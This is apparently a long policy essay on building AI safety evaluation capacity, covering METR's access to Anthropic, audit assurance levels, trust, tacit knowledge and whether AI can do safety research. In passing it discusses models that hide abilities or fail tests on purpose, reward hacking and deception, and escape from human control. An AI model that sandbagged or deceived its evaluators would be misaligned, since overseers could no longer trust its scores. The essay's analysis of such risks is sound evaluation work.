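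Terms did not improve steadily over the year, since Anthropic could still edit the summary of METR's later Mythos 5.1 evaluation.

In the largest job, from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews. As usual, METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic provided internal training measurements and benchmark scores for unreleased models. This was more than METR had expected, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on the company's records and staff.

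In mid-October, while that work was still under way, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

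The terms for the assessment published on 5 November were looser. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The work began two months before the October announcement, which may explain the looser terms. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers learned that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before and what kinds of evidence were missing, but they had to trust METR's reading of the missing evidence.

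Anthropic said it was redacting information that could help other developers build AI faster. This is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, since publishing that information could speed up the whole industry. But an outsider can't tell whether a redaction protects a training method or hides an embarrassing number.

Brinsa compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though not yet twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just under twofold, and it considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public would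 not have known how close the judgement was without an outsider who had read both versions.

### Assurance levels

Phrases such as "independently evaluated" can describe anything from a ten-day test to eleven weeks inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors check more of what the company tells them instead of accepting it.

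AAL-1 corresponds to best practice in January 2026, when the paper came out. Auditors at this level rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation, including AI used only internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

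Suppose a company claims that no unreleased model had access to the open internet last month. An auditor could accept a written answer from the security team, which would take little more than a day. A more thorough auditor would read the network logs and question the engineers who maintain them. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that the logs were complete and that the company was not running its models on other computers. This last step is much harder because it requires proving that something does not exist.

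METR's November assessment had some features of AAL-2, because it covered a whole company's research and used a great deal of private data. It still fell well short of ruling out deception, because Anthropic supplied the data and could refuse requests.

Higher audit levels reduce how much readers have to trust the company, but they require it to share more secrets with the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Another option is to have an AI system summarise material that the company can't share directly, though someone would have to check the summary.

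An audit's findings can also go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. The paper recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding if any of those assumptions stops being true. In a demand spike, a favourable audit from the previous quarter might be of little use, but the auditor's passwords, contacts and knowledge of the company's systems would let the auditor start a new audit quickly.

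### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic made the best-known argument that trust is fragile. He proposed an "asymmetry principle", that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 college students to imagine 45 news events about a large nuclear power plant in their community and to rate how much each would affect their trust in its management. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, had a much larger effect than good news, such as a year with no reported problems. The only reassuring event with a substantial effect was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal authority to shut the plant down.

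These were students reacting to imaginary events at a power plant, whereas a company deciding whether to share a model has contracts, lawyers and often years of dealings with the evaluator. Still, there is reason to expect some asymmetry even from a calm decision-maker, because a leak reveals more about an evaluator than a year without one.

Suppose, using invented rates, careful evaluators have a 1% chance of leaking a secret in any year and careless ones have a 20% chance. A company starts with some probability that its evaluator is careful, then updates it by Bayes' rule after one year.

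| Probability that the evaluator is careful | After a year without a leak | After a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 5% |
| 80% | 83% | 17% |
| 95% | 96% | 49% |

A year without a leak multiplies the odds that the evaluator is careful by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, while a leak divides them by 20. It would therefore take about fourteen clean years to make up for one leak. The effect of a leak also depends on how much the company trusted the evaluator beforehand. A company that began 50% confident that its evaluator was careful is almost sure after a leak that it is careless, while one that began 95% confident is undecided. The more confident company might also doubt that the leak came from the evaluator, in which case it would lose even less trust.

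Later research found a similar role for prior trust. In two surveys on the nuclear power industry and the food supply, reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), good and bad news had different effects, but people's initial trust in the industry also mattered. According to *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), Slovic attributed the asymmetry to psychological tendencies, which Siegrist and Cvetkovich called "negativity bias" in 2001. But prior attitudes could explain part of his result if they shape how people read the news. Students who already distrusted nuclear power would have readily believed in a cover-up and dismissed a year without problems.

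Clients may therefore be more tolerant of a mistake by an evaluator with a long record. After METR's two security incidents, Anthropic still gave it more access later in the year, but this is weak evidence of tolerance because neither incident appears to have exposed a company's secrets. A new evaluator that leaked something in its first month would probably not get another chance. The asymmetry also gives evaluators a motive to hide small failures. When an evaluator discloses them, as METR did, its clients have more reason to believe that nothing went wrong when it reports nothing.

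### Closeness and independence

The working relationships that give an evaluator access to a company can make outsiders doubt what it reports. METR has been unusually open about this. In its account of the spring pilot, it wrote that it depends on good relationships with companies and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. Partly for this reason, it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

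An editor with no ties to the industry might also cut a weak and irrelevant claim. But readers can't judge an omission, so they have to trust that METR would have kept the claim if it had been stronger.

Financial conflicts of interest are the easiest to reduce. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Its funding comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as AISI. It does accept free access and tokens, and its website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as providers. Tokens don't fund salaries, but an evaluator that lost them would have less to work with, and donations could not replace access to an unreleased model.

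Personal ties are harder to remove in such a small field. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its own question with a flat no. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw under such rules. The same small circle also writes the standards. Three METR staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did people from Apollo Research and Transluce, though it would be hard to write a competent standard without anyone who had done the work.

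METR's record partly answers Gyges. METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public, and it disagreed with the company about a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. But in both the March and November reviews, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Neither review shows what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic wanted to release it anyway.

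Brundage and colleagues propose rules that would make an evaluator's independence depend less on character. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between a company and its auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. The waiting period would make it harder for auditors to hire experienced people now, because much of the relevant experience is inside the companies.

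A company could also use several evaluators with different backgrounds. Anthropic is already working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. A large consultancy can bring habits of confidentiality from other industries, and its staff have little reason to socialise with AI researchers in Berkeley, although it may know less about how AI evaluations go wrong. Two evaluators who reached the same conclusion separately would be more convincing than one, if both had seen the important evidence.

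### What a law can compel

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't send its examiners away, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges treats this difference as decisive because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

Requests from outside have the same weakness. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. His letter was a request, not a legal order. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

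A law could require companies to admit auditors and hand over specified records. It could also end silent exits and give a regulator the full text of a report even if the public sees only part of it. Evaluators would face less pressure, because they would no longer need to stay on good terms with a company to be let in again. METR ran its first pilots in early 2023 and got desks at Anthropic about three and a half years later. It spent much of that time waiting for companies to agree to better terms, and a mandate could end that wait on the date it took effect.

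Competence is a separate problem, and the shortage of auditors is only part of it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught their models to do well on those benchmarks. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against agreed rules, but an AI auditor, even with full legal access, would have no agreed way to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

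Requiring audits by law could make confidentiality harder to protect. A company that chooses its evaluator can check the evaluator's security first, but under a mandate it may have to admit people it doesn't trust, and each additional auditor is another possible source of leaks. The company might then give auditors only what the law requires and send every question through its lawyers. Anthropic, by contrast, has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on risk. Lawmakers can't easily require that kind of openness, such as an engineer mentioning that a document the company had to hand over is misleading. They could reduce the company's fears by licensing auditors based on their security and punishing leaks, but this would again take time to set up.

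Readers would also have to believe the findings. Slovic's students rated a board with the power to close the plant far above any other reassuring event, which suggests that legal authority can itself create trust. But a government body can lose credibility, as the American testing centre may have done when it stopped publishing its results. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Once it had carried out enough inspections to have a track record, readers could rely on them instead of judging each auditor for themselves.

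## Codified knowledge

Codified knowledge is knowledge that has been written down, such as standards, papers, protocols, courses and code documentation. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down, and often cannot fully write down. An inspector can hold every auditor to the same standard only if it is written down. Documents are also easy to copy, so in a demand spike a good protocol could reach fifty new teams in a day. What those teams could do with it depends on how much of the experts' practice it captures and how much has changed since they wrote it.

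### From practice to a usable document

Turning know-how into a document that strangers can use takes four steps. Someone watches an expert do the job and records each decision, because experts who describe their work from memory can leave out what they do by habit. A person who was not there then tries to do the job from the text alone. The author corrects the text wherever that person got stuck or went wrong, and someone keeps it up to date afterwards. The trial with an outsider is the easiest step to skip, because the author can follow the text and has no reason to suspect a gap.

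METR's published steps for estimating time horizons are clear, but they still leave decisions to the reader.

| Written step | What a newcomer still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Fix failures that have nothing to do with ability | Whether a failed run shows a broken tool or a model that can't use the tool |
| Run every task six times | Whether a run that crashed halfway counts |
| Check runs that look like reward hacking | Which runs look suspicious, and when a short cut is legitimate |

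An evaluator who has read hundreds of runs can quickly decide how to judge a disputed one. A newcomer could learn some of that judgement by reading a dozen disputed runs, each with the decision and the reasons for it.

Researchers often fail to record their test settings. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) recommends stating the exact model version, the test dates, the instructions given to the model, its tools and the number of repetitions. Only seven of the 40 studies it sampled identified the model version precisely. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined a much larger set of papers that evaluate language models. Of those with full text available, only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation.

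A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a company wants to show that a new model won't help criminals shut down a power grid. It might argue that the model failed the relevant tests, that the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities, and that monitoring would catch an attempt anyway. Each claim needs evidence and a list of assumptions, such as that the model did not recognise the tests and fail them on purpose. The finished document would probably contain the scores and describe the monitoring, but it could easily omit an engineer's hunch that the model would have succeeded with two more weeks of work on its tools.

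Writing the argument out lets an outsider find the weak step. METR did this in March with Anthropic's sabotage risk report, a similar document.

### Nuclear weapons and the limits of documents

The classic evidence that documents are not enough comes from nuclear weapons. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), a summary of their academic work on the subject, Donald Mackenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh argued that people could in effect uninvent the bomb, because part of the knowledge needed to build one exists only in its designers and would die with them.

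In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet scientists set out to copy it, and Stalin gave the work top priority, but it still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also began by trying to copy the bomb, which several British scientists had worked on. The British project also took longer than the original and produced a significantly different design.

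American designers later told Mackenzie and Spinardi that even programs of up to a million lines of code did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was shrinking fast.

Missing know-how was only one cause of delay. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so we can't tell from the four years how much the gaps in Fuchs's documents slowed it down. Both countries eventually succeeded, and Mackenzie and Spinardi accepted that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

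In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear warheads, began work on extending the life of the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. For this it needed Fogbank, a classified material that it had stopped making in the early 1990s. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. The old plant was gone too, apart from a small pilot plant.

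NNSA knew this was one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process, and to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime. The new plant opened about a year late, and the agency did less work in the pilot plant than planned. It also put off developing a substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

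In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and the overrun came to $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby.

The missing detail was an impurity that the warhead needed. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, which explained that staff had rebuilt the process for making Fogbank from historical records but produced a purer material than before. They then had to change the process to put the impurity back.

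NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that it had needed to recreate a whole production capacity and that the loss of experienced staff had made this harder. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a recipe, because the records were good enough to rebuild a process, but that process made the wrong product. GAO also noted that the plant's late opening matched the programme's one-year delay almost exactly, so lost knowledge doesn't account for the full cost. If the plant had opened on time, staff might have found the impurity early enough to avoid the delay.

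An evaluation team could make the same mistake by running an old test on newer software. If the old software stopped every run after eight hours and nobody recorded this, scores would rise on new software without that limit, and the team might conclude that models had improved. Teams can guard against this by keeping old logs and repeating a known result before trusting new ones, as METR did when it changed its software in January.

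### Tacit or only unrecorded

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This covers both skills that nobody can put into words and facts that nobody happened to record. The need for an impurity in Fogbank was of the second kind, since chemists could write it down as soon as they had found it. If much of what experts know consists of such unrecorded facts, better records could replace more of it than the nuclear cases suggest.

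Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, had AI agents write code to reproduce the results of 40 recent machine-learning papers, and tested how much the agents could recover of what the papers left out. Following the sociologist Harry Collins, they looked for three kinds of omission: details that authors expect readers to know from earlier papers, the feel for whether something is working that comes from doing it, and the habits that a whole research community shares.

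Two general coding agents missed the official results by 66% and 80% on average, with code that wouldn't run counting as a complete miss. A system that Li and colleagues built on the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, missed by 10%. It could use code from related papers, run and correct its own code, and consult a store of practices learned from reproducing other papers. In two of the three subject areas, the miss rose to about 50% when the system could not learn from running its code, and to 37–39% without the store of practices.

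Most of what these papers left out could therefore be recovered by trial and error. But the experiment could not have found unrecoverable knowledge, because its definition of tacit knowledge includes only what an agent can work out given enough resources. The system could also compare its results with the published ones, while safety evaluators often have no known right answer to compare theirs with. If a model hides an ability, the test runs without an error and returns a low score.

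Some judgements may never be codifiable. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) discusses a distinction by Collins and Martin Kusch between actions that people perform the same way each time, which a machine can copy, and actions whose rules a social group keeps revising, such as writing a genuine love letter. Running a fixed set of tests is mostly the first kind of action, while deciding whether to believe a company's explanation for a missing log is closer to the second.

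### What the field has written down

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest summary of the evidence. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write it for governments. Editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between because a yearly report could not keep pace with the field. Officials can use it to learn what experts agree on, but would need other documents to run a test.

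Auditors have a first standard for evaluators and the four proposed assurance levels. Researchers have several reporting checklists, most of them from medicine. One of these, TRIPOD-LLM, has 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that none of the existing checklists fits the most common kind of AI evaluation, in which researchers try a named model on a task. They have proposed a 13-item checklist for it, called VERSIO-AI. A checklist is little help with facts that a company won't release. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI developers disclose and whose average fell from 58 to 40 over its last two releases.

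Course materials such as ARENA's are among the better-tested documents, because teachers see in every class where the text confuses people. Incident records are weaker. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from news reports. These reports may describe what went wrong, but they rarely include the model version, logs and permissions that another company would need to check for the same fault. Companies have those details, but where reporting is voluntary, they have legal and reputational reasons to keep them private.

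The research literature on AI safety has grown quickly. The conference count mentioned earlier covered all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The AI model put each paper into one of four classes, then sorted the safety papers by subject. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, as safety papers. There were nine in 2019, 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 at the two conferences held so far in 2026, so 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later.

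The largest subject was interpretability, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Only 55 papers were about testing for dangerous capabilities, 53 about monitoring and nine about AI control. People handling an incident would probably need these last three subjects first, but the count misses much of the work on them because it excludes workshop papers, preprints, blog posts and company reports. The border between safety and neighbouring subjects such as reliability is also unclear, and the count weights minor and important papers equally.

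### Three rates of ageing

Results about particular models go out of date fastest. Iacono examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. At publication, the newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. If time horizons double every 89 to 131 days, as METR estimated in January, the best models' time horizons grow four- to ninefold in 281 days. Iacono picked the studies for variety, so they can't show how common such delays are.

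Larger samples support the same conclusion. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model in a study and the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the typical paper tested models well behind the best available at the time, and that this gap was growing. They also estimated that about half of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general, so readers may apply old results to new models.

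An old result is still evidence about the model the researchers tested, provided others can check it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) treats models with downloadable weights as never retiring, since people can keep running them. People may lose access to models that only the developer hosts.

Methods seem to last longer, though the evidence is thinner. METR kept its method of calculating time horizons when it replaced its software and enlarged its set of tasks. Li and colleagues built a store of practices with one AI model, and it also helped all four other models they tried. This suggests that such knowledge isn't tied to one model, but it is little evidence of how useful the knowledge will be in five years. ARENA's new chapters show that methods also go out of date.

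Nobody seems to have measured how long general arguments last. Toby Ord's 2014 essay on timing used a survey forecast that is now old, but its reasoning about lead times still applies. Brooks's law has been in use since 1975. However, these are both arguments that lasted, and the ones that failed are harder to remember. An argument can also fail suddenly if it depends on a test result. A safety case that relied on models being unable to break into a hardened network would have failed in November, when two models solved AISI's Zero Energy range.

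Writers can keep a document useful for longer by separating the parts that go out of date quickly from the parts that last. In a safety case, for example, the main text could contain the argument, with test results in a dated appendix and a note of which new result would overturn each claim.

### Plans written for later

Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance of an AI crisis, because governments that start negotiating from scratch will probably be too slow. Its example is a US-led draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The draft set out how countries would phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, and it was ready years before they agreed to do so in Kigali in 2016.

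Chatham House gives three conditions for a dormant agreement to be usable. The drafters must settle its core, including the main obligations, the wording and, in general terms, how to manage compliance. They must make the rest adjustable, preferably in modules that governments can match to the crisis. The agreement should also be able to use existing enforcement bodies, even if it creates new ones.

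The same approach would suit a model law, a text that legislatures can copy and adapt. A model law drafted in January 2026 might have required special safeguards for any AI model with a time horizon above 20 hours. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A better draft would put the duty to have safeguards in the law itself and the threshold in a schedule that a regulator could revise every few months.

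Emergency procedures also need the agreed triggers and named roles discussed earlier. Chatham House suggests that a trigger could activate powers such as demanding data from a company or temporarily restricting a system, subject to judicial limits. After the inadequate international response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, humanitarian agencies adopted a system in which a designated agency leads on each kind of need, such as shelter or health. No international body has an equivalent role for AI incidents. Regular drills would show whether people who didn't write a procedure can follow it.

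A finished draft can't create the political will to adopt it. The Kigali example is a success chosen in hindsight, and there seems to be no count of drafts that were never used. A government in a hurry may also adopt a plan because it is ready, even though it was written for a different crisis. Drafters can reduce that risk by stating on the first page which situations the plan is for and when it was last reviewed.

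### Documents that AI can apply

Reading all 2,328 conference papers at an hour each would take one person more than a year of full-time work. AI systems can search such a collection far faster and can also carry out the procedures it contains. This makes it worth writing down knowledge that used to interest only a handful of colleagues.

Suppose a protocol takes W hours to write and U hours a year to maintain, people or AI agents use it n times a year, and each use saves s hours of staff time. Over a useful life of T years, the net saving is

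T × (n × s − U) − W

Frequent use makes a protocol worth writing mainly when its content lasts. In a hypothetical example, a protocol takes 40 hours to write and ten hours a year to maintain, saves two hours per use and lasts two years. It saves more time than it takes only if the team uses it more than 15 times a year, so a team that trains two newcomers a year has little reason to write it. If an AI agent follows it every week, the team saves a net 148 hours over the two years. If the protocol goes out of date after six months, weekly use saves a net seven hours.

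Gaps in the record also matter more when the reader is an AI agent, because an agent may carry out an odd instruction that a new employee could ask a colleague about. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) cites research that treats undocumented business rules and working conventions as a limit on what coding agents can do. It also cites work in which language models extracted useful tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour, so AI may be able to help with the first draft of a protocol. Someone would still have to test the draft, because agents could repeat a mistake in it across a thousand automated runs.

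When no method recovers the tacit knowledge, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* suggests handing the task to people. An evaluation protocol could do this by marking the points where an agent must stop and ask a person, for instance before discarding a suspicious run. Recording each answer with its reasons would give the next version of the protocol another worked example.

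## How far AI can replace missing capacity

An evaluation protocol that requires an AI agent to stop and ask a person depends on having someone suitable to ask. Training someone for this role takes years, and by then the agent may no longer need their help. This possibility is a serious objection to building preparedness capacity early.

If AI could do safety research as well as people can, funders could buy research labour as computing time. A research lead may take eight years to develop and can work only so many hours a week, but a company can start a thousand copies of a trained model in an afternoon. The copies would not need mentoring, resign or lose knowledge between emergencies. In the curve for the cost of hurried building, *a* would be close to zero and T_min would fall from months to hours. A funder who pays for training in 2026 might get a research lead in 2034, long after software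 could do the same job for much less. Funders would then do better to invest the money and spend it on computing power when demand spikes.

### Research with a clear score

One skill a funder would hope to buy this way is research taste, which MATS found to be among the scarcest. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of it, namely designing experiments on a given problem and drawing the right conclusions from them. Its eight machine-learning tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested only describes experiments, so that programming skill doesn't affect the result. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

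Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, but didn't let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. It probably beat a typical expert by more, since it was compared with the best attempt on each task.

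AI agents have also done well at some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce faults in another model, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one at a time. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and kept revising the method to improve the model's scores on public safety benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

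Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods outperformed the researchers' methods. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results. An agent that can keep revising has an advantage over a person with one working day, but it would have the same advantage in an emergency.

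The broadest evidence is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

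Doubling overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much larger. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

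research speed ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the speed of research takes nine times the labour if computing power is unchanged. Cotra estimated four to nine times to allow for uncertainty, then raised her estimate to about ten because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. She considers this very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a cruder measure, reporting an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

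Under the same formula, a safety team with ten times the labour but no extra chips would work only about 3.2 times as fast. A funder who planned to buy AI researchers during a spike would therefore also need chips for their experiments, when many others wanted them too. Outside researchers might also have to use weaker AI than the company they were examining. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the data include its unreleased models.

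### Work that is slow to judge

Companies have improved their models quickly at coding and mathematics, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This training is harder when nobody can define success or when the result takes a long time to appear, and both are true of choosing a new research direction.

METR's capability update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that depend on this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An organisation that needed a new test within a week could not have relied on a model to design it alone. An evaluator might still have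 saved time by adapting one of the designs, and the verdict of "not useful" doesn't show how close the best one came.

Models also do poorly at choosing between safety projects. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers had strong preferences. People would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the model may have been barely better than chance. The researchers' shared preferences can also be wrong, and a model that disagreed with them for good reasons would score lower.

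An AI model can be strong at programming and still make poor research decisions. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. The person leading an investigation has to make both choices before any results can be scored.

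TasteVal leaves out much of this difficulty, because its tasks supply the research problem and give quick feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared models' final scores with the experts', regardless of chip time. The ratio of model to expert scores has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no recent acceleration, while the compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Models' speed in reaching an expert's result is therefore improving much faster than their ability to surpass it. That speed is very useful when researchers already know what a good answer looks like, but less useful when nobody has found one.

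AI has achieved less in real work than some forecasts predicted. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the forecast tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. AI may still have doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic, because a researcher can save a lot of time by handing over many short tasks, but she then has to divide up the work and combine the results herself.

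### How long the limits last

The consultancy trial of summer 2025 shows how quickly conclusions about AI can become outdated. Besides the eight consulting firms, Schons and colleagues tested agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with help from a member of METR's staff. Each model made eight attempts, all of which scored between 30 and 40%, far below the best firms. Most of the agents wrote a plausible unlearning method and fitted it into the existing code, but only a few ran any unlearning to completion, and none completed the evaluation that was meant to follow. Schons and colleagues concluded that AI could not yet replace the right consultancies.

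A little over a year later, Jaffe and Sherburn used Claude Opus 4.8 to carry out every experiment in TasteVal. This is much the same work that the agents failed to finish in 2025: turning a written description into code, running it and reporting the result. Nobody seems to have repeated the consultancy trial with current models, but a funder would be unwise to use its 2025 scores to plan for 2027.

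Progress has continued within 2026. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud describe a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Participants worked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covered a single task with a measurable result, so it can't show whether newer models help as much with choosing the task.

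Judgement may improve quickly too, which makes it risky to train someone on the assumption that AI will never do her job. Let p be the probability that AI can do the job by the time demand spikes. If it can't, her training is worth V. If it can, she may still be worth a smaller amount, R, perhaps as someone who checks its work. The expected value of training her is

(1 − p) × V + p × R

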